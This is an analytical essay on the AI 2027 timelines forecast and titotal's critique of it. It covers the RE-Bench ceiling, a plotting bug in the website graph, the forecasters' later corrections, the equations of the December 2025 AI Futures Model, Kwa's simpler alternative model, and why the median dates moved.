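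When titotal had a program fit the ceiling along with the curve's other parameters, the resulting curve was already almost flat, which would mean that AIs never saturate RE-Bench. titotal didn't believe this result, but offered it as evidence that the data alone couldn't support an extrapolation. Lifland replied that a fit with a maximum of 0.5 should be given no weight, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores were probably possible. In fact, about a tenth of human runs had scored above 1.22.

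Lifland was right to use that knowledge, but human scores show what scores are possible on the benchmark, while the curve is supposed to describe what AIs will achieve. Setting the AIs' ceiling at 2.0 assumes that they will eventually pass 1.5, which the forecasters considered about the level of the best human, so the data determine only when they will pass it.

titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, saturation would take forever. The forecasters had written that changing the upper bound "doesn't change the forecast much", because a change of 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. But 1.75 and 2.25 are both comfortably above 1.5. The AI Futures Project said that METR's own ceiling estimates had informed the choice of 2.0. For all seven RE-Bench tasks, the midpoints of those estimates average 1.67, which is below the range the forecasters tried. With a ceiling of 1.67, a score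 of 1.5 is 90% of the maximum instead of 75%, and at the same k a logistic curve takes twice as long to get from half its ceiling to 90% as it does to get to 75%.

### The dates the simulation used

The program sampled the saturation date from ranges the forecasters had entered by hand and never used the RE-Bench data. titotal noticed that Lifland's and Jurkovic's distributions both peaked about half a year before the fitted curve's. But Lifland's median was well after the curve's, because his 80% range stretched to January 2031.

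In the first version of the critique, titotal called this probably the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up, saying the forecasters had left the saturation date out of their parameter tables. But the ranges were in fact in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal had been looking at a later summary table. After the team pointed this out, titotal added a correction and apologised for calling it a falsehood, but maintained that the write-up implied the curve's output went into the model.

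The April 2025 text, preserved in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, shows the two ranges directly below the fitted curve, under the heading of overall forecasts. The AI Futures Project argued that readers could tell from this that the forecasters had adjusted the result, since two forecasters who both used the curve's output would have arrived at the same dates. It also pointed to the forecasters' explanation that the curve probably overestimated the pace of progress slightly, because no new record was set in the first three months of 2025. It agreed that the text hadn't been fully clear.

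The tables answer the charge that the forecasters concealed their dates, but the explanation beneath them is less satisfactory. If the curve was too fast, saturation should come later than it predicted, yet Jurkovic's range, August 2025 to November 2026, was earlier than the curve's at both ends. Lifland based his own range partly on a second reason, that the curve allowed for too little uncertainty. Neither reason explains why Jurkovic expected faster progress than the data suggested.

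Using the curve's dates would have moved Lifland's forecast earlier and Jurkovic's later, so the substitution didn't consistently favour an early superhuman coder (SC). Because of it, though, readers who were impressed by the fit or objected to it were judging something that had no direct effect on the forecast. Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" the substituted dates, but nobody outside the team could tell how much.

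titotal also questioned why the method began with RE-Bench. The forecasters had to guess when it would be saturated, and then the time horizon, doubling time and research speedup on that date. METR had already measured current time horizons and their doubling time. titotal thought that saturation might help a forecaster estimate the time horizon, but not how quickly it would double afterwards, and that the simulation should have started from the current data.

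Lifland conceded in June 2025 that the team should plausibly have dropped the step, which was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon study. In December the AI Futures Project "basically" agreed that the RE-Bench section had no point and blamed a lack of time. It still defended choosing a ceiling by judgment and adjusting a fitted trend when there is reason to think it is wrong. Both are ordinary forecasting practices, and the second is hard to avoid when a benchmark has so few data points, but here the judgments replaced the fitted dates entirely.

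### The graph on the website

The graph appeared in a box on the AI 2027 website that explained why the team forecast an SC in early 2027. It showed METR's measured 80% time horizons and a curve that continued steeply upward to tasks of several years in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph with new results added.

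titotal spent several weeks asking the team about this curve and then devoted a section of the critique to whether they had been "sending out a false graph". Some of the problems were with the data points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 30 minutes instead of 15, a whole doubling too high. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were missing, although METR had measured both. The team explained that their horizons were too short to be meaningful, but titotal wondered why GPT-3's two seconds should be meaningless when GPT-3.5's eight seconds were not. Later versions included the missing models, and the curve fitted them poorly. (By December the AI Futures Project was partly discounting GPT-3.5 as well, which makes the original cut-off look rather arbitrary.) Alexander also posted a graph of 50% horizons with an 80% label, and corrected it when titotal told him.

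A bigger problem was that the published curve hadn't come from the timelines model. Lifland confirmed this to titotal and said the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The curve made each doubling 15% shorter than the last, while the simulation's superexponential growth used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, a ten-year horizon arrives after 28 months at 15% and 37 months at 10%. The team had also adjusted the curve after adding data points, a step the simulation didn't include. The graph didn't indicate which of the two methods it illustrated or whose inputs it used.

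The AI Futures Project later explained that the curve was a simplified version of the time-horizon method that left out AI's help with research. The larger reduction per doubling could be seen as a crude substitute for that help. The team had set the curve to reach SC at roughly the right time for the story, using a threshold close to Lifland's ten-year median, so the curve couldn't serve as evidence for the scenario's date.

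In June, Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reached SC in March 2027, the date in the story, and agreed that the curve didn't represent them well. He apologised and said the team would fix this in future communications. In December, the project added that replacing the curve with a real run had been on Lifland's to-do list before publication, but he ran out of time.

### A doubling of the wrong quantity

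While preparing its December reply, the AI Futures Project found that the curve didn't match its caption either. The plotting code made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

On a logarithmic chart, a point's height is proportional to the number of doublings between some starting value and the horizon. Suppose the starting value is one second. A horizon of eight seconds is then three doublings up. Doubling the logarithm gives six doublings, or 64 seconds. Doubling it again gives 12, or 68 minutes, and a third time gives 24, or more than two working years. These steps multiply the horizon by 8, 64 and 4,096, whereas each step in the intended curve would have multiplied it by two.

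The code also used a slightly wrong formula for the 15%. The error made little difference, because the logarithm doubles only a few times between eight seconds and a few years.

titotal had already noticed a symptom of the larger bug. On the published curve, going from 8 to 16 seconds took about a year and a half, while going from 16 to about 30 took only one year. That is a reduction of a third, which neither 10% nor 15% could produce. titotal took it as a sign that the curve came from some other model or included AI's help with research. Nobody seems to have suspected the plotting code until months later.

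The bug mattered most in the middle of the curve. When each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, much of the curve's rise comes near the end. The published curve rose more evenly, so it was higher than the intended curve in 2025, although the two were similar at the start of 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, the published curve was at the fringe of the simulated runs that reached SC in March 2027. The intended curve was fairly typical of those runs, though still higher in 2025 than the most central one.

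### Did the graph understate the case?

Soon after the scenario's release, METR measured OpenAI's newest models. Alexander wrote that their time horizons "land on the faster curve we predicted", rather than METR's seven-month trend. Kokotajlo said it was too early to call, but that the new data seemed consistent with AI 2027's "controversial superexponential prediction". titotal objected that a result close to this curve could not be used to judge the model, because the model hadn't produced the curve.

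The AI Futures Project apologised for not using a real run but argued that "we understated our case". The published curve was higher in 2025 than the forecasting model's central run. AI models that landed on the published curve were therefore ahead of the central run, and a graph of that run would have made them look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

This argument is right about the direction, but it changes what the evidence is supposed to show. AIs that beat the model's central run are a sign of fast progress, but also a sign that the run was too low, so they don't show that the model predicted well. Alexander and Kokotajlo had presented the results as a successful prediction, which would have been harder to do with the real run on the graph.

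The new results also couldn't test acceleration, the most disputed part of the prediction. METR had already reported faster growth since 2024, and in the AI Futures Project's blog post *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a plain exponential at that rate reached METR's one-month threshold in 2027. Another round of models on that trend fits the exponential as well as a superexponential curve. In December, the project conceded that the results had been only minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling rather than superexponential growth.

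Errors in the data points had the opposite effect. Leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 made the curve look better, and plotting Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes probably put it closer to a curve that was too high in 2025. So the argument that the graph understated the case applies to the height of the curve in later comparisons, not to the graph as first published. The argument also stops helping the project once new models fall below the curve. Anyone who compared AI progress with the published curve later in 2025 would have thought progress was further behind the scenario than the model's own runs implied.

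The project thought titotal had overestimated the importance of this. The caption stated the 15% and didn't mention the timelines model, which most people who saw the graph on social media had never heard of. They would have taken the curve as roughly how AI improves in the story, as the team intended. This is a fair defence of the graph as an illustration, but a weaker defence of the posts that compared new results with it, because those posts treated the curve as a prediction that the data could support.

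### Changes to the write-up and the website

titotal had written that the forecasters' text "straight up misrepresents" parts of the code. The AI Futures Project rejected that description but made a series of clarifications. The table also includes an earlier correction and leaves out the May 2025 update of the model.

| Date | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, four days after publication | Timelines forecast | The upper end of Lifland's all-things-considered range becomes "after 2050" instead of 2050 |
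| July 2025 | Website graph | Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from 30 minutes to 15 |
| 22 November 2025 | Scenario's opening page | A note says that nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was the most likely year at publication, and that the medians were somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Timelines forecast | A disclaimer says that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment and is highly uncertain |
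| December 2025 | Timelines forecast | The remark that the RE-Bench ceiling hardly matters now applies only "within this range" |
| December 2025 | Timelines forecast | The doubling time "as of March 2025" gains the words "extended as a long-term trend" |
| December 2025 | Timelines forecast | The labels for exponential and other growth now apply before AI's help with research |
| December 2025 | Timelines forecast | Notes explain the speedup bug, withdraw the argument about release delays, and say that the benchmarks-and-gaps method measures horizons against top experts |
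| By December 2025 | Timelines forecast | The project reports adding that the saturation dates are "informed by but not only derived from" the logistic curve |
| By December 2025 | Website graph | New text explains the curve, and a revised graph adds real runs of the model |

Lifland promised most of the clarifications on 19 June, the day the critique appeared. In October, his and Jurkovic's forecast still had none of the wording changes that the table dates to December. For about six months, new readers of the forecast could make the same mistakes unless they also found the critique or Lifland's comment under it.

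An SC requires 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each working 30 times as fast. Lifland had estimated how long it would take to reach this point after AIs matched human speed and cost, mainly by asking how soon costs would fall thirtyfold. In one of the December notes, he wrote that he should have considered speed and the number of copies instead. He now treated a gain in speed as equivalent to multiplying the number of copies by the square of that gain, so the requirement became a 27,000-fold (30² × 30) increase in parallel labour.

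Correcting the mistake makes the gap longer. On RE-Bench, the number of tokens (units of text) that AIs needed had fallen tenfold in about four months. Lifland treated this as a tenfold gain in speed and therefore a hundredfold gain in parallel labour. At that pace, meeting the requirement would take about 0.7 years. Using Epoch AI's data, he estimated 1.9 years. A simple thirtyfold fall in cost would take about half a year at the RE-Bench rate and 0.6 to 0.9 years at Epoch's typical rates. His published median for the gap was 6.9 months, so the corrected estimates would add between two months and well over a year of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland recorded the mistake in the appendix but did not change the forecast's medians.

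## How the December 2025 model works

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model, a new simulation, on 30–31 December 2025. It replaced both of the April timelines methods and a separate forecast of what would happen after the superhuman coder (SC) milestone. The April program used a guess for the research speedup when SC arrives and interpolated back to the present. The new model calculates the speedup at each moment from what AIs can do at that point.

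The calculation is a loop. Computing power, human programmers and AI programmers determine how many experiments a company can run. Experiments improve the software, and better software combined with more computing power raises effective compute. Higher effective compute makes AIs better at coding and at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Those better AIs speed up the next round of research.

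The AI Futures Project divides the simulated future into three stages but uses the same equations throughout. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. ACs must get as much done with 5% of the company's computing power as today's human coders would without any AI help. This is easier than reaching superhuman coder (SC), which also requires far more speed and many more copies. The second stage ends when an AI also matches the best human researcher's research taste, which makes human researchers obsolete. The third leads to superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

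### The equations

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon study, spent about an hour with two of the developers and then summarised the equations in a comment under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the release post. The first defines effective compute:

E = C × S

Here C is the computing power a company uses for training, and S is software efficiency, which measures how much further each unit of computing power goes thanks to better methods.

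The model treats coding as a continuous range of tasks. As E grows, AIs can do a larger share of them, following an S-shaped curve. The labour on any one task i is

G_i = H_i + η_i × A_i

H_i is human labour, A_i is the computing power the company spends on running AIs for that task, and η_i is how much human-equivalent work each unit of that computing power does. For tasks that AIs can't yet do, η_i is zero. Once they can do a task, η_i keeps rising with effective compute. The model spreads people and computing power across the tasks in the most productive way, then combines the tasks into total coding labour:

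L = (∫ G_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the least labour matter most, and extra labour on other tasks makes up only slightly for the shortage. This is a softer version of the Amdahl's law limit that Newman raised in April.

Doubling the number of coders doesn't double the speed of a project, so the model takes roughly the square root of L. A hundred times as much coding labour then counts as the same coders working ten times as fast. The next equation combines this with computing power to give experiment throughput, X:

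X = (α × K^r + (1 − α) × (√L)^r)^(1/r), with r ≈ −0.155

K is the computing power available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65 because extra computing power also has diminishing returns. The weight α sets how much of the work depends on computing power. Since r is negative, a company with unlimited coders would still have to wait for its experiments. The developers are very uncertain how much faster research would go in that case, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times.

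To see how strong this bottleneck is, suppose unlimited coding labour would make research 20 times as fast, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. Suppose also that AIs do their share of coding tasks at no cost, while computing power for experiments stays fixed.

| Share of coding tasks AIs do | Coding labour | Equivalent speed of coders | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
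| 90% | 32 times | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.9 times |

With these inputs, AIs that do 90% of coding speed up experiments by less than a factor of two. In April, Lifland's median research speedup at the superhuman coder (SC) milestone was 8.5, and the program didn't require any explanation of how AIs that could only code would produce it.

Research taste, T, multiplies throughput. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of the best in a thousand at 3.7, so the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. AIs take over from the researchers they surpass, and the company's overall taste is the average. If everyone below the AI's level moves up to it, an AI as good as the median researcher raises the average by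 only about 12%, while one as good as the best in a thousand more than triples it. AI taste therefore adds little at first. With Kokotajlo's settings, AIs reach the median researcher's taste in about May 2030, when they already make coders roughly ten times as fast.

The last equation closes the loop:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency improves. T × X is research effort, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

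### Why doubling research effort doesn't double growth for ever

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, T × X / S^β. If β were zero, doubling research effort would double the growth rate permanently. The forecasters had unknowingly assumed this in the original April program. When β is positive, faster progress increases S, which lowers the growth rate again.

Suppose a company's research effort has always doubled every year, and one day AI makes it permanently twice what it would otherwise have been. The table shows what happens to software.

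| Years after the boost | Growth rate compared with normal | Lead over the normal path | Lead if growth stayed doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | none | none |
| 1 | 1.33 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.14 times | 10 months | 24 months |
| 5 | 1.02 times | just under 12 months | 60 months |

The boost gives the company the effort it would have had a year later anyway, so it never gets more than a year ahead. These figures are the same for any positive β, as long as effort doubles every year. Growth stays above normal only if AI's contribution keeps increasing, which happens in the full model as AIs improve.

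The formula implies that S^β grows in line with the total research effort so far, a rule that Lifland's May update had already used for its research stock.

### How time horizons set the requirement for AC

The model uses time horizons outside these equations, and only to determine how much effective compute an AC needs, as Halstead, one of the developers, explained in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The developers first simulate progress without AI help to estimate effective compute at each date. They use these estimates to convert METR's trend of horizons over time into a trend of horizons against effective compute. They then extend that trend until the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold for AC, and take the effective compute at that point as the amount required.

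The S-shaped automation curve must reach 100% there. An ordinary logistic curve never does, so the developers use one that would level off at 105%. They set its steepness to match their estimate of how much AI already speeds up coding.

Lifland's median threshold for AC is 125 years, which is about 19 doublings from GPT-5's 26 minutes if a year has 2,000 working hours, as in the April model. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, near Lifland's median. If every doubling needs the same increase in effective compute, an AC needs about 600 million times GPT-5's effective compute, which takes nearly nine years to reach. With Lifland's median doubling factor d of 0.92, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before at the same rate of compute growth. An AC then needs only about 37,000 times GPT-5's effective compute, which takes a little over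 four and a half years.

The 125-year threshold for AC is more than twelve times Lifland's April threshold of ten years for SC, even though AC is the easier milestone. Raising the threshold from ten years to 125 adds only about five months on the superexponential curve in this example, compared with 20 months on the exponential one.

The model's dates will differ from these, because it doesn't assume a constant tenfold increase each year. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay AC, while AI's help with research brings it forward. A forecaster who thinks even a 125-year horizon wouldn't be enough can also add a gap, a further increase in effective compute required before AIs count as ACs.

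### After AC

Once AC arrives, time horizons no longer affect the results directly, and progress depends mostly on research taste and computing power. Taste alone can sustain an acceleration only if each doubling of effective compute raises taste by more than β doublings. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by 0.248 doublings, and β is 0.315. If taste were the only source of the research speedup, each doubling of that speedup would therefore take about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo trusted this part of the model less than its timelines because few people had studied the question.

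### What changed and what stayed

The AI Futures Project designed several features of the model with the criticisms of its predecessor in mind.

| Problem with the April model | December model |
|---|---|
| The RE-Bench step had little purpose, and the simulation ignored its fitted curve | No RE-Bench step |
| The benchmarks-and-gaps method added up guesses about six further gaps | One optional gap, with research taste as a separate ability |
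| The speedup formula implied that AI had slowed research down in 2022 | The speedup comes from the coding tasks AIs can do and their research taste |
| The authors hadn't compared simulated runs with the past | Every simulation starts in 2012 |
| Trying other inputs meant editing a file and running the code | Anyone can move sliders in a web tool and see the new trajectory |

The model still depends on METR's trend, 80% time horizons and a personal judgment about what horizon an AC needs. It is still a Monte Carlo simulation and keeps the old superexponential formula, now applied to effective compute. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the project calls the rest intuitive guesses. In effect, the model is the time-horizon method with a much better account of how AI speeds up research, and the method Lifland had preferred in April remains only as an optional gap.

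The forecasters made the model more complex, although titotal had thought that even the April version had too many adjustable numbers for so little data. Kwa counted 33 in the December version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The project agreed that simpler is better, all else being equal, but argued that leaving out an important influence only forces a forecaster to adjust for it by intuition. That is a fair defence of modelling experiment compute or hiring, but it doesn't do much to justify inputs that are themselves intuitions, and readers now have many more of those to check.

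The developers answered that most of the 33 inputs matter little. The web tool puts the five most influential inputs under its main graphs, and users can switch off some of the model's features. According to Kwa's summary, the date of AC depends most on how superexponential horizon growth is, on the present doubling time and on the horizon threshold. All three were also among the most disputed inputs in April.

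### How much depends on the curve

When Kokotajlo made horizon growth purely exponential and left his other inputs unchanged, his forecast for AC moved five years later, to 2034. It moved to 2030 when he also set the doubling time to about four months, close to the recent trend. A forecaster can therefore reject superexponential growth and still expect AC within a few years, provided the recent pace continues.

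Kokotajlo doubted that it would. He thought the most likely cause of the recent speed-up was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They couldn't keep scaling it up at that rate once it made up most of their training costs. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where there was no reason to expect superexponential growth, so he leaned against treating the speed-up as an early sign that horizons were about to rise sharply.

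Another developer ran a similar test in the web tool after a commenter noticed that changing d also changed the time from AC to superintelligence. Raising d to 0.99 moved AC to January 2040 and superintelligence to March 2044. Lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead moved them to December 2039 and February 2044. Both results fit the developer's guess that either change delays AC into a period when computing power grows more slowly, which also slows progress after AC. In the model, slower growth in inputs also delays a late AC further.

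Kwa found that the forecast date for AC could range from 2028 to 2049 depending on d. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine such an influential number, and preferred to estimate something more direct, such as how much AI speeds up people's work. The forecast's dependence on d is a serious weakness, because Lifland's own judgments of task difficulty had implied different values for it.

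The AI Futures Project reasonably replies that readers who reject superexponential growth altogether can set d to 1 and choose a lower threshold for AC. One physicist who rejected it thought a one-month horizon might already be enough for a superhuman coder. An exponential that again starts at 26 minutes and doubles every 5.5 months reaches one working month in just under four years, sooner than the superexponential curve reaches Lifland's 125 years. Readers therefore have to judge the shape of the curve and the threshold together.

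A commenter under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised a deeper problem with using d to move the date. The arguments for superexponential growth are about how time horizons grow with effective compute. They don't show that an AI needs less effective compute to replace a programmer. If horizons rise faster than expected but the AIs' real abilities don't, perhaps the threshold should be raised too, which would leave the date of AC unchanged.

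One of the developers replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an AC. That is true if a 125-year horizon means the same thing on every curve, but Kokotajlo wasn't sure that it did. He said he might need a different threshold for his exponential test, because switching curves changed how he interpreted horizons in general. His 2034 date is therefore less informative than it looks, because he changed the curve but not the threshold, and the two should probably change together.

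### Other criticism of the model

One commenter objected that a threshold of three years, let alone 125, was far longer than the horizon AIs would need to automate most coding and make experiments and research taste the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was too long, which was a big part of why he had set his own threshold lower. The commenter also found it unclear whether a three-year horizon meant doing a three-year project with the same feedback a human gets from a manager, or with less.

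A reader of the project's blog gave another reason to think the threshold was too high. METR had measured horizons with basic scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. Better scaffolding could break a long project into parts that a program can check, and an AI might build such scaffolding well before it could do the whole project unaided. Lifland answered that METR had since tried other set-ups, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and had become somewhat more confident in its measurements. He still thought the concern was valid and said it could justify a slightly lower threshold.

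Others thought the model too optimistic about recent trends. One commenter cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that companers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would cost about a million times as much. Lifland said he had allowed for a temporary acceleration by choosing a present doubling time longer than the recent trend's. Whether he allowed enough depends on how much of the recent progress came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't easily measure.

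Commenters also disputed whether to measure progress by effective compute at all. One pointed out that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, fits a straight line against calendar time better than against the industry's revenue and investment. If AI progress behaves the same way, the METR trend might stay straight even if spending slowed. Another cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, which found that cumulative production predicts costs slightly better than time does. When someone plotted the chip data against cumulative investment, the fit improved a lot, though time still did slightly better. The two approaches give nearly the same forecast while spending grows steadily, but diverge once it slows, which the model projects will happen in the 2030s.

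Research taste is harder to check than coding. Kwa doubted that averaging researchers' taste captures the influence of the few people who set a company's direction. He also questioned the extrapolation beyond humans, where an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good. The developers replied that the model caps taste at extreme levels, and that a survey of 12 people, which they admitted was very thin evidence, supported the formula within the human range. Another commenter objected to treating taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute, arguing that researchers learn which experiments are promising by running experiments, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit taste as well as throughput, and the model may overestimate how quickly AIs improve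 at research.

Kwa went further than criticism and built an alternative with eight parameters in about 15 hours. His note for METR describes a model with no time horizons, no superexponential growth and no separate research taste. AIs never automate all of AI research, only a growing share f of it:

f = σ(v × (log E − log E₅₀))

E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AIs can do half the work, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's success curves. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousand times as much effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and more than 200 million times as much if it is 4.2.

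Kwa also applied Amdahl's law strictly, so the tasks left to humans limit the speedup. The median date for 99% automation was still 2032. He got a date after 2036 only by assuming both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns, with progress otherwise continuing. He concluded that the AI Futures Model's results were fairly robust to simplification.

Kwa's model is good evidence that forecasts for the early 2030s don't require superexponential horizon growth. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because Kwa took his inputs largely from other timelines models and from asking around. The milestones also differ. Kwa's is the automation of 99% of research tasks, which include much more than coding, while an AC has to do every coding task. His model shifts the uncertainty mainly to v and β, which are also hard to measure.

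Testing either model will be difficult. Kwa thought he couldn't usefully test his against the past because AI had automated so little research before 2025. Simulating past years with the AI Futures Model can reveal absurd results like the 2022 slowdown. But its developers chose inputs using past data and their own estimates of past speedups, so a good fit to those doesn't independently test the model. In January 2026, titotal called for more validation in reply to a reader's question about the AI Futures Model. titotal wasn't excited about revisiting it but expected to look at it eventually.

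Future data may not settle the matter either. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so a 125-year horizon only has meaning for an imagined, extended set of tasks. Building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would need to know whether horizons were still growing exponentially. He also noted that, because of how METR fits its curves, a model that improves on some tasks can get a shorter measured horizon. He would have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, but in December 2025 nobody had a series of good studies to extrapolate from.

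## Why the medians moved, and how the change was reported

The December 2025 model put the automation of coding years later than the April model had. In early January 2026, several news outlets reported this as an expert postponing the end of humanity, with superintelligence moving from 2027 to 2034. The forecasts had moved by much less than seven years. Measuring the change requires comparing the same milestone, forecaster and statistic before and after.

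### Comparing like with like

The AI Futures Project made such a comparison when it announced the new model. The comparison used Lifland's inputs, the superhuman coder (SC) milestone and the old time-horizon method, which is simpler than the benchmarks-and-gaps method.

| Model | Growth of time horizons | Median-parameter date for SC |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, time-horizon method | Superexponential | January 2027 |
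| April 2025, time-horizon method | Exponential | September 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superexponential | December 2031 |

The new date is about five years later than the old superexponential date and three and a quarter years later than the exponential one. The project set out to explain the five-year difference, because Lifland's median inputs in the new model are superexponential too. The full simulations also differ by about five years. The new model puts the median for SC in 2032 and gives a 9% chance that SC arrives before August 2027, the old method's median.

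The shift is smaller when measured from other starting points. The benchmarks-and-gaps method, which Lifland trusted more, had an April median of December 2028, and the new model's median is between three and four years later. By December the project had also corrected the time-horizon method, which moved that method's median to November 2029. The new model's median is a little under three years later than the corrected one, so corrections to the old method account for nearly half of the five-year shift.

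### What made up the five years

| Change | Effect on SC | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year later | New measurements (0.6 years) and other re-estimates |
| Less help from AI with research before SC | About 2 years later | Diminishing returns, which Johnson had prompted Lifland to add in May; the bug that titotal exposed; the authors' new way of calculating the speedup |
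| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later | The authors' own new projections |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year later | A limit that reviewers of the scenario had raised in April |

Only the 0.6 years can clearly be attributed to new evidence, which showed that AIs' 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's old median inputs predicted. The 0.6-year figure may make progress look too slow, because it ignores 50% horizons, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The project said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new data had. It did not say how much of the remaining 0.4 years of input changes came from new evidence and how much from reconsidered judgments.

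Weaker AI help accounts for two years of the shift, through two changes. The new model includes diminishing returns to research, which the April model ignored. The April model also made AI's help grow too quickly on the way to SC. The bug caused half of that second difference, and the other half arose because the formula Lifland had intended was still more optimistic than the new model.

The bug therefore accounts for less than one year of the shift, because its share is half of an unstated part of two years. Fixing the bug delays the April method's superexponential run by about five months, which allows a rough estimate. If five months is half of the second difference, the full difference is ten months, which leaves 14 of the 24 months for diminishing returns. That is close to the 13-month delay Lifland measured when he added diminishing returns in May. The agreement may be partly luck,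 since he measured that delay across a full simulation with mixed kinds of growth, but it suggests that the bug explains roughly a tenth of the five-year shift.

The shift in the medians can't be divided exactly among the changes, because the effect of each change depends on which others come first. Suppose SC needs 60 months of progress and research goes at twice the normal pace, so it takes 30 months. Raising the requirement to 72 months adds six months, and then lowering the pace to 1.5 times normal adds 12. In the opposite order, the slower pace adds ten months and the higher requirement adds eight. The total is 18 months in either order.

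It is also hard to know how much credit critics deserve for the year that comes from modelling experiments. Newman had argued in April that some bottleneck would hold research back, and Greenblatt had named computing power for experiments as the serious one. But Tom Davidson's older model of AI research already included that bottleneck, so the forecasters could have taken the idea from there. The year from slower growth in computing power and staff seems to come from the forecasters' own rethinking. The other changes probably also made this effect larger by pushing SC into the 2030s, when the forecasters expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

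Readers of the project's blog disagreed about the shift. A physician approved of the team changing its conclusions when the model improved, even though new data hadn't forced it to, and compared this to how good clinical risk models develop. Another reader, who thought the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2031, said the team had lost some trust over such a drastic slowdown. The physician is right that forecasters should use a better argument when they find one, but a median that can move five years on so little new evidence was never precise enough to support much confidence in a particular year.

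### From "about 3 years" to "3–5 years"

The project changed its summary of the shift after publication. In the 31 December wording, preserved in LessWrong's audio feed, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave "about 3 years longer timelines" to full coding automation, "mostly due to" lower expectations of AI's help with research. The current text gives about three to five years and replaces "mostly" with "in significant part". A reader's comment under the blog version also quotes the three-year figure, which confirms that it appeared in the earlier text.

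A different choice of comparison is a more likely reason for the new range than the project's 8 January correction, since 3.25 and 5 years are the differences from the old exponential and superexponential runs. The correction fixed an unspecified problem in the comparison of the old and new models. According to notes the project added, it moved the new model's SC dates back slightly and made the step from SC to superintelligence a little slower. A slight change can't by itself turn three years into five. Comparing the old median for SC, August 2027, with the new median for the Automated Coder (AC), late 2030, also gives about three years, but this would understate the shift because AC is the easier milestone. The project left no note explaining the new summary, so the reason remains a guess.

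The softer wording about the cause fits the breakdown better, because weaker AI help accounts for two of the five years, less than half of the shift. It accounts for most of the shift only if one also counts the year from modelling experiments.

### The forecasts for AC

With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for AC was late 2030, while his all-things-considered median was mid-2032. He put a 10% chance on AC arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2085 or never. The model's own 90th percentile was earlier, at 2062.

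Lifland added the time for two main reasons. First, the model probably contained mistakes and limitations nobody had found yet. In April he had chosen 2030 for SC when his preferred method gave December 2028, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance this time because the team had tested the new model much more thoroughly. Second, the model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would delay AC a little, at least if companies can't fully rely on AI-generated data.

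His April caution looks wise only when judged by his later model, because it was still too early to check the SC forecasts against events. But allowing for undiscovered mistakes was sensible, since the project had to correct its comparison of the two models just over a week after the release.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave a median of 2029 for AC. In one published version of the announcement he keeps that median, but in another he adds a year, making it 2030. In both he widens the range, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050.

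He found the decision difficult because the model clashed with his intuition that AC could not be more than five years away. He had learned to trust such intuitions, and his 2021 post had relied on them almost entirely, but he wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He thought two obstacles were plausible. Today's AIs may be too poor at continual learning (learning on the job after training), and they may need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. He wasn't sure AIs had to overcome either one before they could speed up research dramatically.

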